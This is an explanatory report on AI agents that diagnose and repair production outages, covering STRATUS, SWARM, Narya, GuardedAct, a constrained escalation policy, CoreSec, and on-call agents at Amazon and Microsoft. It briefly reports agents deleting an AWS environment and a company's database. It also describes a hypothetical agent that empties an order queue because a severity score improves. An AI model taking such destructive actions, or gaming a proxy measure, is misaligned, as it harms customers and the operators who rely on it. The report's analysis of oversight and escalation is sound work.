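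The severity formula counts only alerts, targets and machines, so it misses other harm, such as lost orders. If the shop's agent wrongly empties the order queue, the backlog alert clears and checkouts speed up. Severity falls, so STRATUS would keep the change even though real orders are gone. Relying on a single measure would also have missed one of the AIOpsLab faults, in which every program reported a healthy status while 115 of 117 requests failed. STRATUS detected that fault only because it also sent test requests. A similar check for the queue would compare the number of orders with the card processor's records before STRATUS keeps the change.

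An undo can also run correctly and still leave the system broken. *SREGym* includes a failure in which programs give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. After a brief shortage of computing power, the retries keep the system overloaded, much as they did at Exchange Online. If an agent's change caused such a shortage, reversing the change wouldn't stop the retries. When a system is near the limit of its capacity, an agent may therefore have no low-risk way to test a diagnosis.

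Repair attempts take time even when each one is harmless. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which also classifies agents' actions by reversibility, leaves time out of its model because nobody can recover it. That makes sense for deciding whether to undo an action, but an agent deciding whether to try another repair should consider how long it will take. A limit of 20 commands does little to control the total time, since one command can take a second or an hour.

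STRATUS's results on AIOpsLab show how quickly further attempts become less useful. It repaired six of the 13 faults within four minutes and two more within 14 minutes. Of the remaining five, it repaired one after 33 minutes and gave up on the other four after 22 to 35 minutes.

Suppose an engineer takes 30 minutes to repair an outage after being paged, as in the shop. If STRATUS pages only when it gives up, the 13 outages last 23 minutes on average. If it pages after four minutes and keeps trying, the average falls to 16 minutes, but STRATUS interrupts the engineer seven times instead of four. Paging at the start would shorten the average by only another minute and a half, and would interrupt the engineer all 13 times. The best time to page would differ for another system, but a team can work it out from its own agent's repair times. Once the engineer starts changing the system, the agent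 has to stop, because its undo is reliable only while nobody else is making changes.

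## Predicting the effect of a fix before applying it: SWARM and Narya at Microsoft

STRATUS finds out whether a repair works by trying it. An agent can learn more from the same attempt if it first writes down what the repair should do. Sometimes it can predict the result well enough to skip a repair that would fail or do harm. Researchers at Microsoft and two universities have built systems that compare repairs. SWARM calculates how each repair would affect network traffic, and Narya tries different repairs on different machines and counts the results.

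### Writing the prediction down

A useful prediction specifies a measurement, the size of the change, a deadline, and a result that would count against the diagnosis. Before rolling back the 14:00 release, the shop's agent might write that failed checkouts will drop from 30% to below 5% within two minutes, and that a rate still above 20% would make the release an unlikely cause. If the agent can't name any measurement that should change, it probably doesn't have a real explanation yet and should gather more evidence.

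Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* also describes finding a fault as a repeated cycle of proposing causes and testing them. *Method and evidence*, a lesson for software developers, recommends writing three hypotheses, each with a read-only test and the result that would rule it out. It warns against making several changes at once. If an agent rolls back the release, restarts the database and adds servers, and the shop recovers, nobody knows which change worked or which might cause trouble later.

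The agent has to write the prediction before it sees the result, because a language model can explain almost any graph after the fact. The program around the model can enforce this by blocking a repair until the agent has recorded a prediction, and by comparing the prediction with the result rather than leaving that to the model. At Knight Capital, the result would have immediately contradicted a prediction that removing the new code would reduce the runaway orders.

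### How much a prediction can prove

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the release is at fault. If it is right, failures will drop within two minutes of the rollback nine times in ten. If it is wrong, they will drop anyway two times in ten. Out of 100 such incidents:

| | Failures drop in two minutes | Failures don't drop |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right (70) | 63 | 7 |
| Diagnosis wrong (30) | 6 | 24 |

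The diagnosis is right in 63 (91%) of the 69 incidents in which failures drop, but in only 7 (23%) of the 31 in which they don't. When failures don't drop, the agent should usually undo the rollback and turn to its other hypotheses.

The test is only this strong because failures rarely drop when the diagnosis is wrong. Many short outages end on their own, such as when a card processor fixes its own fault. If failures would drop within two minutes in 60% of the misdiagnosed incidents, a drop would raise the agent's confidence only from 70% to 78%, and no drop would lower it to 37%. If the figure were 90%, the result would provide no evidence about the release.

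With a later deadline, a drop in failures is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, but no drop is stronger evidence that it is wrong. Suppose that failures drop within 20 minutes in 98% of correctly diagnosed incidents and 50% of misdiagnosed ones. A drop then raises confidence only to 82%, because failures have had more time to subside by chance, while no drop lowers it to 9%.

A repair can also work for a reason the agent didn't expect. Rolling back the payment program restarts it, which empties its memory. If a fault also present in the older version were filling the memory, failures would still drop within two minutes but return a few minutes later. The agent can check for this by also predicting that memory use will stay flat for ten minutes. It could also restart one server without rolling it back. If that server's memory fills up again while the rolled-back servers stay healthy,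 the older version fixed the problem.

More specific predictions make lucky recoveries less of a problem. If the agent rolls back one server at a time, it can predict that each will recover just after its own rollback. Suppose this pattern appears in 80% of incidents when the release is at fault and 2% when it isn't. Seeing it would raise the agent's confidence that the release is at fault from 70% to 99%.

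### Did the system recover, and was the diagnosis right?

Most automatic checks show only whether a repair worked. *E2E-REME* (2026) describes MicroRemed, a benchmark in which a language model writes a repair script, a program runs it, and a check then tests whether the problem has gone. The result is enough to decide whether to stop, undo the repair or try another, but it may be poor evidence about the cause.

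The *SREGym* results show that a recovery is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. In that test, STRATUS repaired 89% of faults after a correct diagnosis and 62% after a wrong one. At those rates, a recovery would raise the probability that a diagnosis is correct from 70% to only 77%. The rates cover several attempts at each fault, so a recovery on the first attempt is probably stronger evidence.

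To answer both questions, an agent needs to predict at least one measurement of what customers experience, such as failed checkouts, and one of the suspected mechanism, such as the payment program's memory use. If checkouts recover but memory keeps climbing, the outage is likely to return, and the agent should keep the incident open. If memory stays flat but checkouts still fail, the agent may have fixed the leak while retries or a second fault keep the service down. In that case, undoing the rollback would bring the leak back.

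### SWARM: calculating the effect of each repair

Faults in a data centre's network can take hours or days to repair, because a technician may have to replace a cable. In the meantime, operators reduce the harm by switching off a faulty link or sending traffic another way. SWARM ranks these options by their effect on customers' connections. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (Namyar, Ghavidel et al., 2025) presents the final version of SWARM. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani et al., 2023) describes the first version in detail, and the figures below come from that version.

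The cloud provider in the study disabled a faulty link if at least half of the links leading up from the same switch were healthy. This rule did not depend on how bad the fault was or how busy the network was. In one simulated example, a link loses about one packet in 100,000. Disabling it crowds the remaining links, and the slowest 1% of connections get at most 3.6 megabits per second, compared with about 14 if the link is left on.

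Then someone cuts a cable elsewhere in the network. Doing nothing gives the slowest connections 2.7 megabits per second, shifting traffic away from the crowded links gives 3.2, and switching the first faulty link back on gives 14.2. The best response to the second fault is to undo the response to the first, but an agent that considered only the new fault would never find that option.

SWARM takes a map of the network, the location and severity of the fault, any mitigations already in place, and a list of options, including doing nothing. For each option:

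1. It draws 32 random samples of traffic from past statistics, each covering 200 seconds.
2. For each traffic sample, it draws 1,000 sets of routes that the connections might take.
3. It estimates each connection's performance. A long transfer gets either its fair share of the busiest link on its route or the speed that packet loss allows, whichever is lower. For a short transfer, SWARM estimates how many round trips the data needs and how long each takes.
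4. It combines the results and ranks the options by whichever measure the operator cares about most.

These estimates only need to be accurate enough to rank the options correctly. When two options are so close that a small error would reverse their order, choosing the wrong one usually does little harm.

Namyar and colleagues tested SWARM mostly on an emulated network, in more than 50 experiments that used traffic patterns from the provider's records. For the most common faults, its choice was never more than 9% worse than the best option. For more complicated faults, it was at most 29% worse, compared with 57% for the best version of the operators' rules. SWARM chose to do nothing in more than 35% of cases. It also chose well on a small physical network of about 30 servers, where the worst option would have made the slowest transfers take more than ten times as long as necessary.

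The researchers also report a 793-fold improvement over the next-best method. This figure compares the two methods' worst cases for the slowest short transfers. SWARM's choice made these transfers take 0.1% longer than the best option would have, and the other method's choice made them take 79.3% longer. The ratio is so large mainly because 0.1% is close to zero, so the 79.3% slowdown is the more useful finding.

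SWARM needs the type of fault as an input, but not the reason a link is losing packets. The main tests also supplied the fault's location. Namyar and colleagues suggest giving SWARM a probability for each possible location instead, which operators would have much sooner. Suppose link A is at fault with 60% probability and link B with 40%. Switching off the faulty link gives the slowest connections 12 megabits per second, switching off the healthy one gives 2, and steering some traffic away from both gives 9 whichever is at fault. The averages are 8 for switching off A, 6 for switching off B, and 9 for steering traffic away from both. Steering is therefore the best choice here, although switching off the faulty link would be better if operators knew which one it was.

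Operators can also check SWARM's forecast against performance after the repair. If the two don't match, the fault may be somewhere else or worse than they thought. Namyar and colleagues recommend updating the inputs and running SWARM again.

### Narya: comparing repairs on live machines

Network traffic follows rules that a program can calculate, but a computer with a failing disk is much harder to model, so Microsoft's engineers compared repairs by experiment. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that began running in Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2019. Narya predicts which physical machines will fail and acts before they do. Each physical machine hosts several virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent.

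Narya predicts failures with 51 hand-written rules and a machine-learning model. One rule checks for two internal processor errors within 30 days. Of the failures Narya predicted, 79% were real, and it predicted 51% of the failures that occurred. The machine-learning model typically gave more than two days' warning.

Narya can then stop placing new virtual machines on the suspect computer, move the existing ones elsewhere while they run, restart the underlying software, send the computer for repair, or do nothing. To find the best action for a given warning sign, it randomly assigns different actions to computers with that sign, then counts interruptions to customers' virtual machines for 10 to 30 days. Once one action is clearly better, Narya uses it for every computer with that sign.

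A second method, a multi-armed bandit, chooses the better actions more often while the experiment is still running. If the results so far give one action a 70% chance of being the best, Narya uses it on about 70% of the next computers. Narya keeps trying the other actions occasionally because the best one can change. For one type of disk timeout, doing nothing looked slightly better at first. In late March 2020, moving virtual machines away became better, and the bandit switched to that. The engineers never found out what had changed.

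In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it covered by an estimated 26% compared with the old fixed policy. Choosing the best available action from the start would have reduced them by 35%. Microsoft has since replaced Narya with a broader system. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* (Microsoft) reports that the new system, in use since 2024, reduced reboots by over 36%. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recommend actions for unhealthy machines using causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating cause from correlation.

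Narya's experiments also showed how often experts' predictions fail. Of the machines with one disk error, 85% failed within a week, so Levy and colleagues expected large benefits from moving virtual machines away. At first they saw no significant effect, because the disks were failing too quickly for most moves to succeed. After a few months, they found that the policy reduced interruptions by about 28%, but mainly because Narya had stopped placing new virtual machines on those computers, rather than because it moved existing ones. They then tried restarting the underlying software, which had worked in a few offline tests, but it failed on all 51 machines because none met the conditions for a safe restart.

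The do-nothing group in these experiments measures how often trouble clears up by itself, which the shop's agent could only guess. During an outage, an agent can't leave half the customers without service for a month, but it can repair servers in stages and compare the repaired ones with those still waiting, at least for a few minutes. A team can also log each prediction its agent makes and whether it came true, then use the log to replace guesses such as the 90% and 20% in the example.

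### Agents that rehearse a repair

Several recent agents test a repair on a copy of the system before using it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, in which a language model proposes repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a program or rolling back its configuration. GuardedAct then simulates each repair in a simplified replica of the system, using the last five minutes of telemetry. It estimates the blast radius, B, by adding up the traffic of nearby services, weighted by how much of the simulation each spends in a degraded state. It then calculates

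confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs, and r is a reversibility score between 0 and 1. GuardedAct runs the repair if the result is at least 0.6 and otherwise escalates to a person.

In 500 trials with five kinds of fault in a test application, 87.4% of the systems recovered within five minutes, compared with 64% when the model's repairs ran unchecked. Repairs damaged 5.2% of healthy services, down from 25.6%. More than half of that reduction came from limiting the model to the five types of repair, which lowered the figure to 14.2% without any simulation. GuardedAct escalated 35% of its actions, so some of the recoveries may have depended on a person approving a repair within minutes.

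The formula also has a serious weakness. Configuration rollbacks have a reversibility score of 0.9, so their confidence can never fall below 0.9. GuardedAct would therefore run a rollback automatically even if the simulation predicted damage to every service. A restart, with a reversibility score of 0.1, passes if its blast radius is less than about 44% of the worst candidate's. A harmful restart can therefore pass just because another option is worse.

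The formula doesn't include the probability that the diagnosis is right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct may run a repair on the wrong service if the simulation shows no harm.

Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, built an agent that recovers networks after cyberattacks. It uses one kind of replica to decide which server to restore first and a more realistic one to test the commands. Across three attacks on a five-server network, the agent's repairs took 15.1% less time to run than those of leading general-purpose models, and its recovery rate was 33.6% higher. *Adversarial Network Imagination* (2026) describes similar rehearsals for telephone networks, entirely in simulation.

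An earlier agent comes closest to using stated predictions as tests. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) described an agent that forecasts the state of the recovery after each possible action. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) added a forecast of the security alerts that should follow. If the real alerts differ significantly, a second model revises the agent's theory about the attacker's methods, and the agent plans again.

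This agent recovered up to 23% faster than leading models, but the researchers measured speed in steps, with a penalty for unnecessary ones, rather than in minutes. Removing the revision step made only a modest difference. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because most test cases needed only about five actions, which leaves little time to benefit from a corrected theory. The agent was worst at predicting alerts during normal activity, when they are mostly false alarms with no pattern. That may limit the method where it matters most, because a successful repair should restore normal activity.

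### What a rehearsal or a small trial can miss

A replica contains only what its builders put into it, so a simplified replica of the Exchange Online gateways would have lacked the hidden defect. Restarting a server in that replica would have looked safe. Testing on a copy is more reliable when the fault is in the data. Eshun and colleagues describe an agent from the software company Databricks that tests a repair on a clone of the affected data, then applies the repair once a user approves.

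Trying a fix on one live server tests it against the real fault, and gives a quick answer when the outage is severe. If 30% of checkouts are failing, a server that is still broken has less than a one in 1,000 chance of completing 20 in a row. At ten checkouts a minute, those 20 take two minutes. If only 1% are failing, the agent needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% sure that the server has improved, which takes half an hour.

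However, a trial on one server may not predict what happens when all twenty get the repair. A repair can look harmless on one server but overload a shared database when applied to all of them. A repair can also fail on one server but work on many. For example, Exchange gateways that failed when restarted singly might have survived if a large group had been restarted together. Before a trial, the agent should therefore check whether the repair would work on a single server if the diagnosis were right. If it wouldn't, a failed trial is no evidence against the diagnosis.

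### When a forecast takes too long

Writing a prediction takes an agent seconds, so it is nearly always worthwhile. Testing one can take much longer.

| Method | What it finds out | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GuardedAct's simulation | Whether a repair would harm other services | About 8 seconds per repair |
| One-server trial in the shop | Whether the repair works on the real fault | About 2 minutes in a severe outage |
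| SWARM | Which network mitigation would work best | Up to 5 minutes for 16,000 servers |
| Gao and colleagues' alert forecasts | Which recovery actions to take, and whether the theory of the attack holds | About 20 minutes for a five-action plan |
| Narya's randomised experiments | Which action works best for a warning sign | 12 to 140 days |

Even a perfect check before the shop's rollback is worth only 90 seconds, so a five-minute calculation would take more time than it could save. An 8-second simulation saves time overall if it prevents a five-minute mistake in at least one rollback out of 37. A perfect check before emptying the order queue is worth 17.5 minutes, so a five-minute forecast would be reasonable there if it were accurate enough, but a 20-minute one would not.

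A forecast is also less useful if the system changes while the agent is making it. If an agent had spent 20 minutes making a plan while the Exchange gateways were freezing, its initial count of working servers would have been badly out of date by the time the plan was ready.

Teams can avoid some of the delay by doing calculations in advance. SWARM prepares its traffic samples before any fault occurs, so afterward it only has to calculate the routes and the effects of each option. An online service could similarly calculate every hour, for each site, whether the other sites have room for its traffic. When a site fails, the agent could look up the answer and check it against current traffic before draining the site.

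## Learning when to act, wait or escalate: a 2026 experiment

GuardedAct uses a formula written by its designers to decide whether to run a repair. An agent can also learn to make this decision from records of past incidents. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose between repairing, escalating, waiting for more evidence and doing nothing, with a limit on how often its repairs may fail. It made 39% fewer false remediations than a fixed list of repairs produced. But it handed more than a third of its decisions to people, which may account for most of the improvement.

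### A cap on mistakes

The method is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Like the POMDP used for data-centre repairs, it describes a system that moves between states as a controller acts on it. A CMDP keeps two totals. The controller tries to make the first, the reward, as large as possible while keeping the second, the cost, under a cap:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

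Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, E means the average over many incidents, and γ makes later steps count for less. A repair that resolves the incident earns a reward of 1, a partial repair or an escalation earns 0, and a failed or harmful repair loses κ points. The cost c is 1 for a false remediation. Dai and colleagues set the cap, ε, at 0.10.

Training enforces the cap by penalizing each mistake. The penalty rises while the agent's mistake rate is above the cap and falls while it is below. Suppose κ is 1 and there are no partial repairs. Without a penalty, acting beats escalating when the repair is more than 50% likely to work. With a penalty of 3, a mistake loses 4 points in total, so the repair must be more than 80% likely to work. This is the familiar action threshold, except that the team chooses a tolerable rate of mistakes instead of estimating the harm from each one.

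The cap counts a pointless restart and a deleted database as one mistake each. It also limits only the average number of mistakes, so a policy can comply and still have some very bad runs. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its cap in the same way. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) is stricter and requires the total cost to stay at zero. A team might accept a limit on the average number of pointless restarts but want no database deletions at all.

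### Three risk scores for each repair

The cap does not account for severity, so the agent also gives each possible repair three risk scores and rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on even one.

To estimate a repair's blast radius, the agent traces service dependencies up to three steps from the repair's target. It estimates how likely each service is to slow down, return errors or run short of capacity within 60 seconds, then averages the estimates over all services. In one of the paper's examples, restarting a database scores 0.70 and clearing a cache scores 0.10. In a system of 41 services, the restart would disturb about 29 services on average, and clearing the cache would disturb about 4.

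The reversibility score comes from a model trained on past rollbacks. It estimates the chance that an undo would succeed within a time limit, and gives less weight to slow undos. Restarting the database scores 0.25 and clearing the cache scores 0.98. The cache score is plausible for a small cache that refills in seconds, but it would be far too high for the caches at Anthropic, because losing them roughly doubles the load on the servers.

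The third score measures uncertainty. Five predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the records, estimate the chances that the repair will work, partly work or fail. The score is their average distance from the mean prediction. If all five put the chance of success at 66%, the score is 0. If three put it at 90% and two at 30%, the mean is still 66% but the score is about 0.4. Wide disagreement suggests that the incident is unlike anything in the records. Agreement is less informative, as it is among several sessions of the same model.

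The restart and the cache clearance both have a 70% chance of success, so an agent that considered only that figure would treat them alike. In a test case, a network fault had cut off the payment service, and the highest-rated repair was to restart a program that holds data, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart's irreversibility (1 minus reversibility) was 0.59, just over the limit of 0.55, so a slightly lower estimate would have allowed it. The agent rejected the restart, drained the service's connections instead and resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

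Separate limits would stop the widely damaging rollbacks that GuardedAct's formula allows. But they can be too strict, because they would reject an irreversible repair that affects almost nothing, such as restarting one idle server.

The agent ranks the repairs that pass by combining the results of eight similar past incidents with a value learned from the logs. A final step, the gate, compares the best repair with escalation, based on how busy the on-call staff are, how important and central the service is, how severe the incident is and how certain the diagnosis is. An uncertain diagnosis favours escalation, while busy staff and a clear diagnosis favour acting.

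### The test and its results

Dai and colleagues used Train Ticket, a test application with 41 services. They injected 11 types of fault into one service at a time, producing 1,664 events. They tried each repair in a separate copy of the system and checked whether it recovered within 60 seconds. This gave 8,320 decision records, of which they kept 15%, or about 1,250, for testing. The agent learned from the past decisions of a simulated operator, which usually favoured suitable repairs but picked at random a quarter of the time.

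The last column of the table shows each method's published false remediation rate divided by the share of decisions it did not escalate, assuming that the published rate covers all decisions.

| Method | Resolved | False remediations | Escalated | False remediations among decisions not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook (a fixed choice of repair for each fault) | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 18.3% |
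| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 21.4% |
| Imitating the simulated operator | 75.8% | 18.0% | 1.4% | 18.3% |
| Learning from the logs without a cap | 77.8% | 13.8% | 49.5% | 27.3% |
| Standard CMDP | 77.1% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.2% |
| Constrained policy optimisation, another method with a cap | 77.6% | 13.2% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% |
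| Full system with one combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Full system without the risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Full system with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% | 22.1% |

In the published results, the full system had the highest success rate and the lowest false remediation rate. Removing the comparison with similar incidents raised the false remediation rate to 15.8%, and removing the penalty on actions that are rare in the logs raised it to 14.1%.

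### How much of the gain comes from escalating

An escalation adds nothing to the cost in a CMDP, so an agent can reduce its rate of false remediation by escalating more. The runbook and the plain language model could not escalate. If the runbook had escalated a random 36.5% of its cases, its rate would have fallen from 18.3% to 11.6%, almost the same as the full system's. In the last column, six of the ten methods are between 17.6% and 18.4%, which suggests that they differ mainly in how much they escalate.

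The paper doesn't say outright which decisions the rate covers. If it covers only executed repairs, the full system made about 7 false remediations per 100 decisions, compared with 18 for the runbook, and the improvement is much larger than the headline figure.

To compare methods at a similar escalation rate, Dai and colleagues also tuned five of them to escalate about 34% of decisions. The full system then resolved 78.4% of cases with 11.4% false remediations. The other four resolved between 76.2% and 77.1%, with 13.8% to 14.8% false remediations. This is the best evidence that the system chooses well which cases to handle itself. However, the standard CMDP and constrained policy optimisation both did slightly worse after tuning, even though they escalated more, so the tuning may have handicapped them. The comparison also leaves out the runbook, and it leaves out the version with one combined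 risk score, so it can't show whether three separate scores are better than one.

Success is even harder to interpret, because it includes incidents that people fixed after an escalation, and the paper doesn't report how many of the escalated incidents they fixed. If people fixed all of them, the agent resolved only 66% of the cases it kept, compared with the runbook's 76% of all cases. The agent's rate equals the runbook's if people fixed 83% of the escalated incidents, and is higher if they fixed fewer.

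The recovery times also suggest that either the simulated engineers were unusually quick or the average leaves out most of their response time. The full system's average was 126, apparently in seconds, compared with 138 for the runbook. Even if the agent's own repairs had taken no time, people would have had to fix escalated incidents in under six minutes on average to produce that figure. The engineer in the shop example needs 30 minutes.

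The measured rate of false remediation, 11.2%, was also above the 10% cap. With the cap at 5%, the rate was 7.8%. Training controls the average rate only on past data, and Dai and colleagues say that their argument is not a formal guarantee. The published training steps calculate the penalty from the simulated operator's logged mistakes, which stay the same whatever the agent learns. For the penalty to work, the code has to reweight those records to match the agent's own choices. A team that needs a rate below 10% should adjust the cap until the agent meets that target on incidents it hasn't seen, which here would mean a cap of about 8%.

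The agent probably had better diagnoses than it would get in practice. When the researchers replaced the true cause with a random one in 30% of test incidents, success fell to 74.8% and false remediation rose to 15.1%. The best model on ITBench-AA, which is a harder task than identifying one of 11 injected faults, scores 56%.

### Escalating less when staff are busy

Dai and colleagues report results for on-call loads of up to 0.8. At a load of 0.5, the full system escalated 27.8% of decisions, and the version with a fixed threshold escalated 37.1%. At 0.8, the rates were 2.8% and 7.2%. Escalation fell by at least 80% in both versions, so most of the fall must come from something other than the adaptive gate.

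The paper doesn't give the rate of false remediation under heavy load. If the agent's repairs were as unreliable then as in the main results, the rate would be about 17%. An agent can therefore meet a 10% cap on average and still far exceed it in the busiest hours.

It is also unclear why the gate learned to respond to load in this way. Its training labels record whether the simulated operator's repair failed, not how long an engineer would have taken to respond. The simulated operator escalated uncertain cases more often when load was high, so the repairs it made at those times were probably safer. The gate may have learned from them that acting under load is safe, though it also considers diagnostic confidence, which should correct for part of this effect. Training the gate on real response times would be sounder.

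There is still a good argument for escalating less when people are busy. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that a system should pass a question to experts only if the expected cost of its own error exceeds the marginal cost of asking, including the delay to everyone who joins the experts' queue later. If the shop's engineer already has three other incidents, each taking 30 minutes, escalating now means a two-hour outage. Correctly emptying the order queue then saves 115 minutes instead of 25, so the threshold for acting falls from 91% to 68%. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, and they tested their method on mathematical and medical questions, not outages.

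A large outage tends to make the agent less reliable just when engineers are busiest. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, show mathematically that a system should escalate less as the human queue grows but more as its own reliability falls. Past a certain point, no policy can keep both the errors and the queue under control. Suppose a team can handle six incidents an hour, 12 arrive, and the agent can be trusted with only 40% of them. The other 7.2 go to the team, and the backlog grows by more than one incident an hour. Changing the escalation threshold can't fix this. The team needs more engineers, fewer incidents or a way to make waiting incidents less harmful.

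### What waiting for evidence is worth

The agent can also wait, but Dai and colleagues don't report how often it did or whether waiting helped. It is difficult to learn the value of waiting from simulated incidents, as Ruzbahani found in *Gather or Act?* (2026), which used a simulated chemical plant.

In the plant, a group of sensor readings stops changing. Either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or the module that digitises the readings has frozen, which takes an hour to replace. Tracing the link takes two minutes and usually shows which fault has occurred. The obvious scoring method, which simulates each option with the actual fault in place, undervalues tracing. The correct repair is among the options and fixes the simulated fault, so it nearly always scores best, and tracing seems only to add two minutes. Under this method, gathering evidence was the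 best choice in fewer than 2% of ambiguous decisions.

Ruzbahani then simulated both faults and weighted the results by each fault's probability given what the operator knew. Gathering evidence became the best choice in 15.5% of ambiguous decisions, and in 33.1% in a harder set of cases with no backup channel for the readings. A backup channel makes investigation less valuable because switching to it is easy and reversible, and reveals a frozen module much as the shop's one-server trial reveals a bad release.

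In the hardest cases, training on the weighted scores cut the average loss, measured against the best available action, by 27%. Where a backup channel existed, the two kinds of scores worked about equally well. Dai and colleagues' records also come from copies of the system that contain the real fault, so they may have the same problem. That doesn't necessarily make them unusable, because Ruzbahani proves that both kinds of scores have the same average under certain assumptions. The simpler kind is noisier, so an agent needs more data to learn from it when investigation is worthwhile.

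### Other designs for deciding whether to intervene

GuardedAct did worse when it escalated more, while Dai and colleagues' agent did better. As Cai and colleagues raised GuardedAct's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of actions it escalated rose from 5% to 80%, and recovery fell from 94% to 65%. When Dai and colleagues tightened their cap from 20% to 5%, escalation rose from 18.4% to 48.2%, and success rose from 76.8% to 80.3%. The results probably differ because Cai and colleagues count only recoveries within five minutes, which escalated cases often miss, while Dai and colleagues count any fix by a person as a success. A team comparing such agents should therefore ask for separate results for the cases the agent kept and the cases it escalated, with realistic human response times.

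ResonAct, an IBM system that monitors groups of AI agents at work, has a much lower bar for intervening. It steps in when the same warning sign persists through several consecutive checks. Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026) report in *ResonAct* that it still wrongly flagged 42% to 73% of healthy runs. Even so, the share of tasks completed rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the intervention is mild. The system adds advice to an agent's instructions before the next step. IBM's product preview so far only detects problems.

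The strongest evidence from live use comes from CoreSec, which finds the causes of network incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes three years of its use on about 712,000 incidents. CoreSec uses fixed rules, not a learned policy, to specify which telemetry must be present, which is decisive by itself and which only supports a conclusion. If essential evidence is missing or sources conflict, CoreSec keeps checking for up to 16 minutes. If the evidence is still inadequate, it names no cause, blocks automatic repairs and passes the incident to an engineer.

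False attributions fell from 18–22% under the previous system to below 1%, and wrongly triggered mitigations fell by more than 80%. The engineers who wrote the reference diagnoses could see CoreSec's answers, so the accuracy figure may be too high. Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge this and point out that the fall in wrong mitigations doesn't depend on those diagnoses.

CoreSec initially declined to name a cause in 10% of incidents. With the same thresholds, that rate later fell to 1.5% because the team looked at which incidents CoreSec couldn't resolve and added the missing telemetry. When CoreSec escalates, it lists the missing data and every component under partial suspicion. Engineers told the team that they prefer this to a confident wrong answer, which takes them about 20 minutes to disprove before they can start the real work.

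## Asking a human to decide: approval prompts and on-call agents

CoreSec passes an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause. Many other agents also stop when they think they have found the cause, because a person has to approve the repair. Approval makes repairs safer only if that person would notice a bad one, and the best available measurements suggest that people often don't.

### A diagnosis at 2:46 in the morning

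The engineers who work on Kiro, the Amazon coding agent that reportedly deleted an AWS environment in December 2025, also use it to investigate their own alarms. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday because a language model's answers were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had ruled out every cause it considered except a bug in production and a problem with scaling capacity. It also recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query behind it.

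The on-call engineer read the brief and replied with one sentence. Somarouthu gives two versions of it, "file the escalation" and "address the production bug", and doesn't say which one the engineer sent or when the answers stopped stalling. The 13 minutes therefore cover only the diagnosis, and the outage lasted longer.

A small program watches the ticket queue and starts a separate agent session for each ticket. The session reads an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that matches the alarm, which leaves room in its context for evidence. For difficult judgments, the session asks models from three different companies, which are probably less likely to make the same mistake than several sessions of one model. If the models disagree, the session gathers more evidence.

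Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, so most of its work is safe to run unattended. The other 3.1%, or one call in 32, may not be. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one command. The Kiro team therefore relies on access controls. Each unattended session gets read-only access by default, a request for administrator rights returns an error, and the session's credentials work only for the task it declared.

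The team also has a separate rule for each kind of action. The agent may draft a code change without asking, because a person will review the change before anyone uses it. It must "never resolve a ticket or change severity"; only people may do either. Closing a ticket can end the search for a fault that is still there, even though it doesn't change the running service.

The agent completes about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. Somarouthu doesn't report how many diagnoses were right, but describes some failures. One outdated line in a reference document led to errors in several tickets before a person noticed. A program that saved engineers' corrections for later sessions also saved unfinished ticket comments, and the agent treated them as lessons. Mistakes like these are hard to catch one ticket at a time, because each new ticket seems to confirm the last.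 The most helpful rule required the agent to test competing explanations before stating a conclusion, and it helped more than any change of model.

In this arrangement, the engineer starts work only when the brief is ready. For a minor alarm, this lets the engineer sleep longer. In a serious outage, waiting for the brief delays the repair, because the agent can't repair anything itself. The alarm should therefore page the engineer at the start of a serious outage.

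### What Azure's agent has to ask about

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can repair faults as well as diagnose them. In March 2026, Microsoft was running 1,300 of these agents on its own services and credited them with mitigating 35,000 incidents. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reported in August that the agent had reached more than 3,000 internal services and processed 1.5 million incidents, resolving "up to 50%" without human help. That may be the rate for the best service rather than the average. Microsoft also doesn't separate the incidents the agent repaired from any it closed as false alarms, so the figure is better evidence of how widely Microsoft uses the agent than of how well it makes repairs.

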